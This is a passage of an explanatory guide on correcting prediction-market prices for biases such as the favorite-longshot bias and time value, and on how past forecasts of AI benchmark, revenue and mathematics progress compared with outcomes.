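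Polymarket fits this explanation less well. Its errors at prices below 10 cents were under 0.6 points and changed direction from one cent to the next, but they should be clearest there if traders generally overrate small chances. The bias should also appear in sports, which has more contracts than any other category, but it doesn't.

A second explanation is that some buyers know the odds are poor but enjoy the chance of a big win, as lottery players do. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe tested a version of this by following individual accounts. The 10% of accounts with the strongest past taste for longshots made 26.6% of the next month's cheap purchases. They lost 22.0% on those purchases, while everyone else lost 20.3%. So the losses are not confined to a small set of habitual gamblers, although a mild taste for long odds shared by most traders would produce the same pattern.

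When traders disagree, the price can also differ from their average belief. Suppose every trader stakes the same sum on whichever side looks better. For each Yes contract priced at 5 cents, a believer puts up 5 cents and a doubter puts up 95, so 5% of the traders must be believers. The believers put the chance above 5% and the doubters put it below, but the price doesn't show how far. If the believers are all just above 5% and the doubters all at zero, the average belief is 0.25%. If the believers are all certain and the doubters all just below 5%, it is 9.75%. The economist Charles Manski published this result in 2006, using extreme assumptions.

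Fees explain only a small part of the losses on cheap contracts. In the period that Bürgi and colleagues studied, Kalshi's fee for traders who accepted an offer was 7% of P(1 − P), where P is the price in dollars. On a 5-cent contract, that is a third of a cent, or 6.7% of the price, compared with a 60% loss. Fees could also discourage people from betting against overpriced longshots. But on Polymarket, cheap contracts lost money even in markets without reported fees, and markets with fees did not have consistently larger losses.

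Traders should be able to profit by selling overpriced longshots until the price falls. On Kalshi, traders who posted offers and bought contracts at 50 cents or more earned 2.6% on average, sometimes within days. But returns on single contracts had a standard deviation of 33%, and few markets were deep enough to interest a professional investor. Heavy trading does not reliably remove the bias, which appeared at every level of trading volume on Kalshi. On Polymarket, the longshots that lost most were in the markets with the most previous trading.

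### The lean toward Yes

The favorite-longshot bias applies equally to cheap Yes and cheap No contracts, but traders also prefer to bet that something will happen. Bartlett and O'Hara (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, studied 41.6 million Kalshi trades and concluded that traders buy too much Yes in markets that mostly settle No. The tendency matters most in what they call single-name markets, which are markets on whether a particular person or company will do something. Edelstein (2026), in *Study's Finding*, reports that traders in those markets bought Yes about 61% of the time, and Yes won about 32% of the time.

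Those two percentages do not prove that Yes was too expensive. If Yes costs 30 cents and wins 32% of the time, its buyers make money no matter how many of them there are. The profits of the market makers, who stand ready to trade with anyone, are better evidence. Market makers earned twice as much per contract in single-name markets as in markets on broad subjects, even though they faced more traders with inside knowledge there. Bartlett and O'Hara attribute the difference to eager buyers of Yes, who lost more to the market makers than the market makers lost to well-informed traders.

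Many AI contracts are of this kind, such as whether OpenAI will release a model by Friday or whether Google will lead a ranking in June. When an event has one contract per company and exactly one company can win, a reader can check for overpriced Yes contracts by adding up the midpoints. If they total 110 cents, the Yes prices are too high by 10 cents in total. The simplest correction is to divide each price by 1.1. If longshots are more overpriced than the favorite, their prices should be reduced by a larger proportion and the favorite's by a smaller one. The check only works if the contracts cover every possible winner.

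### Money tied up until settlement

Interest rates can distort the price of a contract that settles years from now more than traders' psychology does. Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening within three years, and Yes costs 12 cents. A trader who buys No for 88 cents has a 99% chance of receiving a dollar after three years, so the expected payout is 99 cents. But 88 cents in a savings account at 4% would also grow to 99 cents in that time, without any risk, so nobody gains by correcting the price.

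In general, if q is the true chance, r the interest rate and T the number of years, betting against the event and holding the position until settlement beats the savings account only when the Yes price is above

1 − (1 − q)/(1 + r)^T

For a 1% event and 4% interest, this ceiling rises quickly with time.

| Time to settlement | Highest Yes price that leaves no profit in betting against a 1% event |
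|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.3 cents |
| 1 year | 4.8 cents |
| 3 years | 12.0 cents |
| 5 years | 18.6 cents |

The price can also settle below the 12-cent ceiling. Buyers of Yes tie up money too, so someone who cares only about profit would pay no more than 0.9 cents for a 1% chance three years away. Between 0.9 and 12 cents, neither side can profit by moving the price toward 1%, so a few enthusiasts can set it. A 12-cent price on a three-year contract is therefore compatible with a true chance anywhere from 1% to 13.5%.

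The price of a likely event can be too low instead. If something has a 95% chance of happening within three years, Yes is worth 84.5 cents to a buyer who could earn 4% a year elsewhere. Together with the overpricing of unlikely events, this looks exactly like the favorite-longshot bias, even if every trader knows the true odds.

The size of this effect depends on how much interest a trader gives up. If the exchange paid 4% on money in open positions, the effect would vanish. If it paid 3%, the ceiling for the 1% event would be about 4 cents instead of 12. Anyone reading the price of a long-dated contract should therefore check the exchange's current interest rate and whether it applies to open positions or only to idle cash. Traders may also expect to give up less interest because they hope to sell before the three years are up, once others have changed their minds.

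Time value cannot fully explain why longshots are overpriced. Lionel Page and Robert Clemen, who proposed this explanation in 2013, found overpriced longshots on the InTrade exchange only when settlement was well over ten days away. But Bürgi and colleagues studied Kalshi prices only from the last ten days of trading. At 4% interest, holding a 95-cent contract for ten days costs about a tenth of a cent, far less than the error Bürgi and colleagues found.

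### The calibration slope

Le measures the bias with a formula that readers can apply themselves. It uses the log-odds scale, and "logit" is the function that turns a probability into log-odds:

logit(true probability) = a + b × logit(price)

The intercept, a, corrects for a general lean toward Yes or No. The calibration slope, b, moves probabilities away from 50% if it is above 1 and toward 50% if it is below 1. A slope above 1 with an intercept near zero indicates the favorite-longshot bias.

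Le estimated both numbers from trades on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025. On Kalshi, the average slope was 0.99 for trades in the last hour before a contract closed and 1.32 for trades more than a month before. So the earlier prices need stretching on average, but the last-hour prices don't.

For a contract that costs 70 cents and has more than a month left, the log-odds are 0.847. Multiplying by 1.32 gives 1.118, or a probability of about 75%. For a 5-cent contract, the log-odds are −2.944, the product is −3.887, and the probability is about 2%. Both examples assume that the intercept is zero. With an intercept of −0.2, an illustrative value, the probabilities would be 71% and 1.7%, which would undo most of the correction to the 70-cent contract but hardly affect the 5-cent one.

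The slope varies widely by subject around its average of 1.32. Beyond one month, it was 1.74 for sports, 1.73 for politics, 1.36 for crypto, 1.20 for finance and 0.96 for entertainment. With an intercept of zero, a 5-cent contract would have a 0.6% chance at the highest of these slopes and a 5.6% chance at the lowest. Le's six subjects do not include AI or technology, so applying the average slope to an AI contract means extrapolating to a new subject. Le tested a similar extrapolation by using the pattern in some subjects to predict the slopes in another, and the predictions were poor.

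The sample also omits prices below 5 cents and above 95, so applying the slope to a 1-cent contract is extrapolation. The formula would turn 1 cent into 0.23%, less than a quarter of the price, and no data in the study support such a large adjustment.

A reader shouldn't correct in full for both the slope and time value, because both can account for the same gap between price and probability. At 4% interest, a contract on a 2% event one year away can trade at 5.8 cents before betting against it returns more than the interest. So if the slope correction turns a 5-cent price into 2%, interest alone could explain the whole gap. With two months left, interest could raise the price only to 2.6 cents, and most of the gap would need another explanation.

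Yang (2026), in *Are Prediction Market Prices Probabilities?*, uses a different formula, which assumes that Yes is too expensive at every price. The formula converts the price to a z-score on the bell curve, subtracts 0.183 and converts back. Yang estimated this gap from 290,730 settled contracts and questions on six platforms, and found that it was larger for contracts that ran longer. The fitted gap is 0.287 for Metaculus and 0.187 for Kalshi. Metaculus forecasters tie up no money, so interest cannot explain its larger gap, but a general tendency to overestimate the chance that events will happen could.

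The following table compares what the studies imply for two prices. The result from Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe is for Tech and covers only longshots.

| Basis for the correction | 5 cents means | 70 cents means |
|---|---|---|
| Le: slope of 1.32, intercept of zero | 2.0% | 75% |
| Bürgi and colleagues: straight line, all years | 3.4% | 71% |
| Yang: all platforms together | 3.4% | 63% |
| Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe: Tech, contracts weighted equally | 4.0% | – |

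All four lower the 5-cent price, to between 2% and 4%. They disagree on the direction for the 70-cent price, because Le's illustration leaves out the lean toward Yes and Yang's formula has no slope to raise the prices of favorites. Without data on the kind of contract in question, it is sensible to lower cheap Yes contracts a little and leave a 70-cent price unchanged.

A correction that fits past prices well may not improve new ones. Qiu and Qiu (2026), in *Time-Varying Favorite–Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*, fitted a flexible correction to contracts on daily maximum temperatures from December to May and tested it on 310 events in July. The correction improved scores so slightly that chance could explain the gain. The bias also changed during the last two days. Longshots were a little overpriced 30 to 48 hours ahead and slightly underpriced a few hours before the day's peak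 temperature. In the final 12 hours, favorites were too expensive by up to 11 points, the reverse of the usual pattern. Weather contracts differ from AI contracts in many ways, including that they settle every day and so provide thousands of outcomes to learn from.

### What this means for AI contracts

None of these studies measures calibration on AI contracts alone. The Tech category covers more than AI, and Le's comparison leaves out technology launches along with other miscellaneous contracts. A contract on which company has the best model, or on whether a company will announce artificial general intelligence by December, could have a larger or smaller bias than Tech as a whole, or none. The 2% to 4% range for a 5-cent contract therefore comes from other subjects, and it does not yet account for any tendency to underestimate AI progress, which would push the figure back up.

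For the more expensive contracts, the choice of correction often matters less than the choice of crowd. In the LiveBench contract, traders priced Anthropic at 60 cents. Le's average slope would turn that price into 63% and Yang's formula would turn it into 53%, both far from the expert panel's 35%.

Another peculiarity of AI contracts is that some people already know the outcome. Hundreds of employees may know when their company plans to release a model. In December 2025, a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by the 13th. It released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts together made over $13,000 (Drew, *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*).

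OpenAI fired an employee who had allegedly used confidential information to trade on prediction markets. According to the Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, the data company Unusual Whales has flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts on OpenAI-related events since March 2023. Its criteria included account age, trading history and bet size. A lucky newcomer could also meet these criteria, so the count can't show how many of the positions were insider trades.

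Insider trades can be useful to someone who only wants a forecast. According to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*, the exchanges have courted people with inside information, arguing that their bets add a signal. If a release-date contract rises suddenly with no public news to explain it, the rise may well reflect inside information, and correcting the price back down would then discard that information. But rumors move prices too. Bloomberg Government's *Prediction Market Bets Amplify Rumor-Fueled Risks for Companies* describes the main risk for the companies concerned as the rumors that bets can start.

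Insiders know most about matters their company decides, such as a release date, and less about whether a rival will overtake it in a ranking. Nobody has inside knowledge of what AI will be able to do in 2030. If a release contract still costs 5 cents two days before its deadline, insiders have had time to buy and apparently have not, which is a further reason to put the chance below 5%. That reason doesn't apply to a contract about 2030 at the same price.

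## Find the direction in which forecasts of AI progress have erred

Whether a 5-cent contract on a new AI capability is worth less than 5 cents depends partly on whether forecasters underestimate how fast AI will advance. Researchers have tested this a handful of times since 2021 by collecting forecasts on several measures of AI progress and later comparing them with the outcomes. The first two exercises did much to establish the belief that forecasters underestimate AI, but they are now mainly of historical interest because today's forecasters have had years to learn from them.

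### The contests of 2021 to 2023

In August 2021, Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt's research group paid for a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Sixty to seventy people forecast the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by June 30 of each of the next four years. The prizes worked out to about $20 per person per question. These were the results at the first deadline, in 2022.

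| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH: problems from mathematics contests | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU: multiple-choice exams, from school to professional level | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2: recognizing actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, robust accuracy: classifying images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results were outside the crowd's 90% ranges. The only score that fell short measured resistance to deliberate tricks.

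The MATH result depended heavily on timing. A single model, Minerva, raised the record from about 7% to 50%, and its results came out on the day of the deadline. If they had come out a day later, the official outcome would have been about 7%, and the crowd would have looked too optimistic.

Still, the result really did surprise the forecasters. Hypermind's software limited how wide a range people could enter, and the pay was low, but neither problem applied to Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters whom Steinhardt paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast of the MATH record in 2026. The 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

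The results were different a year later. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, scored several crowds' forecasts against the records of June 2023, which were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. He also scored his own forecasts. He had slightly overestimated MATH, where the result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and underestimated MMLU, where it fell at the 66th. The Metaculus crowd expected slightly more progress than he did and was slightly more accurate overall. Hypermind's crowd forecast MATH well but again missed badly on MMLU. Raising the Metaculus forecast for MATH because of the previous year's surprise would have made it less accurate.

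### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Participants in this tournament, known as the XPT, finished their forecasts in October 2022 after four stages. The organizers rewarded accuracy and written arguments that improved other people's forecasts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had settled. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group assigned to what AI achieved.

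| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

We can judge these averages by comparing them with what a calibrated group would have scored. If each benchmark figure is the chance the group gave to a score at least as high as the actual one, a calibrated group would average about 50% over many questions, because outcomes would land above its median as often as below.

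The Olympiad question should be left out of this test because it asked for a year, so it could resolve by 2025 only if AI won early. The three benchmark questions don't have this problem because they asked for scores on fixed dates. On those three, the superforecasters averaged 12.2% and the experts 30.0%. If the three results were independent, a calibrated group would average 12.2% or less about once in 120 tries, and 30% or less about once in eight.

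The three results were probably closely related. In June 2023, GPT-4 held the MMLU record, and a version of GPT-4 with further training in mathematics held the MATH record. If one cause drove all three results, a calibrated group would do as badly as the superforecasters one time in eight and as badly as the experts almost one time in three. So the superforecasters were probably biased toward slow progress, while the experts' record could be bad luck.

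The experts' advantage may also have come from enthusiasm for their subject. On climate technology, both superforecasters and experts expected too much progress, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. If specialists generally expect more from their own technology than outsiders do, their forecasts will be more accurate than outsiders' only when the technology does well. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

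Individual participants did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions suited these formulas because they concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. On the MATH benchmark, however, a forecast of no change would have been very inaccurate. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median may therefore have beaten the no-change formula, but there was no sign that it beat the trend formula.

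Short-range accuracy did not show whose views on catastrophe to trust, as the organizers had hoped it would. They sorted participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, so the most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the rest. A person's record on AI benchmarks might be more informative about AI risk in particular, but four AI outcomes are far too few to tell.

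### A survey of enthusiasts about 2025

The AI Digest survey asked people around the end of 2024 to forecast the following year. According to Epoch AI, the 421 respondents came mostly through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. About three quarters had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. About three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. One would therefore expect this group to be more likely than most to overestimate AI progress.

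The last column of the table shows the actual improvement divided by the improvement the median respondent expected. A figure above 1 means that AI improved more than expected.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Actual gain ÷ expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.8 |
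| Cybench: professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer desktop | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |

Four of the five results were above the forecast, but two of them only barely. Even if the crowd had no bias, at least four of five results would be above the forecast 19% of the time.

The largest miss was on Cybench. Some respondents seem to have relied on a feeling that the test was hard instead of extending the trend in its scores. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because they would attract scrutiny. SWE-bench Verified was the only benchmark on which the forecast was too high. Respondents knew that companies were competing for the top score and expected models to come close to the maximum, which they put at around 90%. It is unclear why models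 fell short. Faulty problems are probably not the whole reason, since Epoch AI found that at least one model had solved 87% of the problems.

Some respondents also gave ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. On each of the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of those ranges contained it, so their confidence was about right. For revenue, only 58% did.

The survey's most striking error was on revenue. The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualized revenue (the current rate of sales extended over a year) of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. The survey had given respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used an OpenAI number from August 2024. The true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth from the starting figure, and the same growth from the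 correct figure would have given $21.8 billion. On a proportional scale, the outdated number can therefore account for roughly half of the error, and faster growth than respondents expected (about 4.8-fold) can account for the rest.

Respondents erred in the opposite direction about public opinion. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. About 0.6% did, up from about 0.4%. Relative to the outcome, this error was larger than the one on revenue, although many respondents probably just picked a small round number.

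The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise the danger levels it assigns to its own models. The median forecast was 60% for a rise from low to medium in cybersecurity, 65% for the same rise in autonomy, and 30% for a rise from medium to high for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three rises happened. If the forecasts were calibrated and the events unrelated, that would happen about 12% of the time, so the result is only slight evidence that respondents tend to underestimate AI progress. They erred most clearly on weapons, where many doubted that models would meaningfully help people with only basic training. A fourth question, on persuasion, could not be resolved because OpenAI dropped the category.

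Respondents who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than the others. Those who gave later dates were slightly more accurate, but chance could easily explain the difference.

The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* announced a new edition of the survey, which resolves at the end of December.

### The expert panel's first outcomes

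The AI Digest forecasters were self-selected. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) chose its experts and also surveys 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public, so it gives a better idea of what well-informed people in general expected. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared some of LEAP's forecasts with events up to October 2026. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, is a member of the panel and also graded his own forecasts. The table combines his figures with those that the panel's organizers and Epoch AI published.

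| Question | Median forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath record, end of 2025 | 31% (experts) | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath record, end of 2030 | 75% (experts) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) record, 2026 | 14% (experts) | At least 33% by early 2026 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
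| Share of US work hours assisted by AI, end of 2025 | 4% (most panelists) | 5.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves or helps to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027 | 10% chance (experts) | Apparently solved in September 2026 |

In the summer of 2025, experts forecast AI scores on FrontierMath. Their forecasts for the end of that year were moderately too low. According to Murphy and colleagues, the typical expert gave a 25% chance to a score above 41.3%, so the actual score of 40.7% was high but within the range experts considered normal. The forecasts for the end of 2030 were much further off. The typical expert gave a 25% chance to a score above 93%, and AI passed that mark more than four years early.

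Part of the jump may come from changes to the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records a revision in June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. When the answer key is wrong, a model that solves the problem gets no credit, so correcting the key can raise scores without any progress in AI. In the extreme case where models got no credit on any of the flawed problems, the 40.7% score at the end of 2025 would have been about 70% of the sound problems. Going from 70% to 94% in nine months would still have been much faster than the panel expected.

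Both crowds forecast the record FrontierMath score for the end of 2025. The AI Digest respondents predicted 40%, while LEAP's experts predicted 31%, even though most of them answered months later. Different starting values explain part of the gap. The AI Digest survey eventually showed a 24% score that OpenAI had measured itself, while LEAP showed Epoch AI's measurement of 19%. But LEAP's experts also expected a smaller gain, 12 points compared with 16.

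Experts underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, but by less than it appears. The panel answered between November 20 and December 20, 2025, and the median expert expected the record to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon afterwards. One reader pointed out that the hard section had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. With so few problems, an equally capable model could easily score anywhere from 15% to 58% on another set. Because the question asked for the best score, the record is also more likely to reflect good luck than bad. Todd gives a higher record of 53% by the end of 2025.

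The task-length question uses a measure from METR, an organization that tests AI models. METR times human experts on software tasks and finds the task length at which an AI still succeeds 80% of the time. When LEAP asked in April and May 2026, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Most of the progress the forecasters expected over eight months had happened in under three weeks, even though they already knew about the earlier misses when they made their forecasts.

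Hardly anyone foresaw AI's progress in research mathematics. Only one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems chosen in 2000, had been solved when LEAP asked about them in 2025. AI seems to have solved another, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, although Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. He had put the chance of an AI solution by the end of 2027 at 7%. He also cites a December 2024 survey in which over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving such a problem.

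LEAP's panelists underestimated the share of US work hours that AI would assist, but overestimated how fast it would grow. The survey gave the share in late 2024 as 2%, based on an early version of an economics paper. A later version implies about 4.1%. The panelists' 4% forecast was therefore double the figure they were shown, while the actual share rose by about 40%, from 4.1% to 5.7%.

The LEAP table also exaggerates how much forecasters underestimate progress, because most of its questions are still open and so far could only have shown a forecast to be too low. Only two rows, FrontierMath and work hours at the end of 2025, concern dates that have passed. Todd notes that his own revenue forecast for the end of 2026, $225 billion, may turn out too high. A fair count should include all the questions due at the end of this year, so it has to wait until then.

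### Which forecasters were closest

According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, experts were closer, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. This matches the XPT and mostly matches LEAP's forecasts from 2025, when superforecasters usually expected the same progress as experts or less. In 2026, the order changed on some questions.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts | Public | Outcome |
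|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath record, end of 2025 | Similar to experts | 31% | 27% | 40.7% |
| Driverless share of US ride-hailing trips, 2027 | 2% | 7% | 5% | Open |
| Task length at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3.5 hours | 3.4 hours | 3 hours | 3.1 hours by May |
| AI reliably completes eight-hour software tasks | 2028 | 2030 | 2037 | Open |
| AI beats the human score on ForecastBench | 2028 | 2030 | 2033 | Likely level in 2026 |

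In the last three rows, all from 2026, superforecasters expected at least as much progress as experts did. The advice to raise superforecasters' AI forecasts by more than experts' is therefore out of date for software and similar skills. It could still hold for driverless cars, where the superforecasters' figure is less than a third of the experts', but nobody will know until 2027 is over.

ForecastBench is the Forecasting Research Institute's test of how well AI systems predict events. The dates in the table come from *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, published by Good Judgment, the company that runs the superforecasters' network. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced that several systems had probably matched superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that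 the human score dates from a single exercise in 2024, so it is weak evidence of what superforecasters could do now. That is a fair objection to calling AI the equal of today's superforecasters, but it matters less here, because the question is whether people correctly foresaw when AI would reach that fixed score. The 2028 forecast looks slow but has not yet failed, since AI has probably only matched the score, not beaten it.

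Computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people in the AI industry gave similar forecasts in LEAP's first three surveys. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of these groups, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. A reader therefore gains little by discounting economists' forecasts as too cautious or industry employees' forecasts as hype.

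Company leaders' forecasts are harder to grade because they rarely include a probability or criteria for deciding whether they came true. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted AI systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Reasonable people could disagree about whether that has happened. Todd's rule of thumb is that things the leaders expected within six months took six to 18 months, or one to three times as long as they expected. However, he chose which statements to count after seeing the outcomes.

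One widely quoted contrast between the leaders and the experts rested on a misinterpreted survey question. Murphy and colleagues reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans in most fields. The question had asked what share of the panel would choose that description in 2030. An expert who expected 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" could still be certain that most would choose something else. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report after criticism, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

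*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from the AI Futures Project, is a better test of very optimistic forecasts because it contains numbers. Todd reports that events have moved only 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario, yet the scenario underestimated AI revenue. It put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

### Many misses, few surprises

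Most of the misses are related, because FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro, METR's software tasks and the Millennium Prize Problems all depend on how well language models reason through hard technical problems.

Todd's explanation of his own errors shows how one misjudgment can affect many forecasts. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace would last. He often forecast a figure halfway between what the old and new paces implied. The faster pace continued, so those forecasts were too low. If other panelists did the same, their many errors amount to a single mistake about the pace of progress.

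On this view, the record since 2021 contains perhaps three separate surprises about what AI can do. Language models suddenly became good at contest mathematics in 2022, they improved across the board by 2024, and the faster pace has continued since. If surprises were equally likely in either direction, all three would be upward one time in eight, so this record is too weak to establish a permanent bias. In some rounds, the crowd also had no clear lean, as with Metaculus on the 2023 benchmarks and the AI Digest respondents on most of the 2025 benchmarks.

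Forecasters also underestimated AI revenue. The AI Digest respondents were roughly right about how capable AI would be at the end of 2025 but expected only about half the actual revenue, so a surprise about capabilities can't explain that error. The superforecasters' revenue forecast of $90 billion for 2026 was also too low. But an outdated starting figure contributed to the first error, and both forecasts depend on the same few companies during one boom, so the two errors are not independent either.

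The most accurate crowds followed AI closely and forecast no more than about a year ahead. Hypermind's traders, the XPT superforecasters and the LEAP panel were further off. Some of them forecast over a longer period, which gives a small error in the yearly pace more time to grow. But LEAP's experts also underestimated FrontierMath over about six months, so longer periods don't fully explain the difference. It may simply be that people who expect AI to transform the world soon forecast well in years when AI progresses quickly. Their forecasts would look much worse after a slow year, and this record contains hardly any slow years.

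The evidence therefore supports raising a broad panel's forecast of a benchmark record or of AI revenue, especially for dates more than a year away. The case for raising a forecast is much weaker when the crowd already expects rapid progress. The AI Digest median for SWE-bench Verified, for example, was 7 points too high, so raising it would have increased the error.

### Public attention, use and the wider economy

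Forecasts of AI benchmark scores have tended to be too low, but the record so far doesn't show that everything about AI happens sooner than expected. The AI Digest respondents expected public concern to rise about fivefold in a year, and it rose by about half. Some of those with the highest forecasts thought that job losses and fears about safety would make AI a leading public issue. The poll question used to measure concern was demanding, since a person can worry about AI and still name the cost of living as the country's most important problem. But a forecaster who assumes that better AI quickly changes what voters care about will overestimate the rise in concern on any measure.

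Forecasts of effects on the whole economy have held up better than forecasts of test scores. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and there has been none. LEAP's experts did expect an effect in the longer run. In 2025, the median expert expected the number of white-collar jobs in the US to grow by 2% by the end of 2030, compared with 6.8% if the recent trend continued. A quarter of the experts expected a fall of more than 4%. Those forecasts could still understate or overstate the effect on jobs. Faster progress on benchmarks is not enough to tell which, because companies also have to buy the systems, reorganize work around them and decide whether to hire fewer people or produce more.

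A trader should therefore treat two AI contracts priced at 5 cents differently if they cover different kinds of events. The usual correction for longshots would lower both probabilities to between 2% and 4%. For a contract that pays out if a model beats a difficult benchmark score next year, that could easily move the estimate in the wrong direction. But surprises on benchmarks are no reason to undo the correction for a contract that pays out if US unemployment reaches 10% by the same date.

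## Read a forecast date

Many of the best-known AI forecasts are dates. A reader has to turn such a date into the chance that the event happens in the period they care about before judging whether the forecast errs toward slow or fast progress.

### From a median date to a chance per year

A median date of 2035 means a 50% chance that the event happens by then and a 50% chance that it happens later or never. Two people with the same median can disagree sharply about next year. One may consider the event impossible before 2034, while the other gives it a 15% chance within twelve months.

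If the median is all a reader has, the simplest assumption is that the chance is the same every year until the event happens. Call that yearly chance p, and suppose the median is m years away. The chance of getting through m years without the event is then one half:

(1 − p)^m = 0.5, so p = 1 − 0.5^(1/m)

For a median nine years away, p is 7.4%. Counting in months (108 of them) gives 0.6% a month.

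Under this assumption, the most likely single year is always the next one. At the end of 2026, the chance is 7.4% for 2027, 6.9% for 2028 and a little less for each year after that. The same forecast therefore has a most likely year of 2027, a median at the end of 2035 and an average around the end of 2039. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) later added a note to *AI 2027* to clarify that the year in its title had been their most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that their medians were somewhat later.

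The full distribution makes the assumption unnecessary. Let F(x) be the probability that the event happens by date x. If it has not happened by date a, the chance that it happens by a later date b is

(F(b) − F(a)) / (1 − F(a))

Forecasting platforms usually show at least the quartiles, the dates by which the crowd thinks an event has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of having happened. In late July 2026, the quartiles for Metaculus's question on the first "weakly general" AI system were September 23, 2026; September 3, 2027; and November 1, 2029. If no such system has appeared by September 24, 2026, removing the 25% chance assigned to earlier dates leaves 75%. The chance of arrival by September 3, 2027 is then 25/75, or 33%, and the median moves to about October 2028.

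Stale forecasts may have left some of that first quarter of the probability on dates that have already passed. In December 2024, the Metaculus forecast for *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* still put 0.4% on dates before March 27, 2020.

A forecast date can also move later without anyone losing confidence in AI. In December 2024, the median on this question was December 2026, and by June 2026 it had moved to June 2028. The wait was two years both times, as it would be for a forecaster who sees a constant 29% chance of the event each year. The move to September 2027 by late July was a real change because it cut the wait to about thirteen months.

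### When some forecasters answer "never"

The mean of several forecast dates is undefined if one of them is "never", and a few very distant dates can make it misleading. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked some of the AI researchers it surveyed how many years it would take until machines had a 50% chance of being able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 70 years, but the mean was 784,000 years because a few people had entered enormous numbers. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) calculated the mean from the raw answers.

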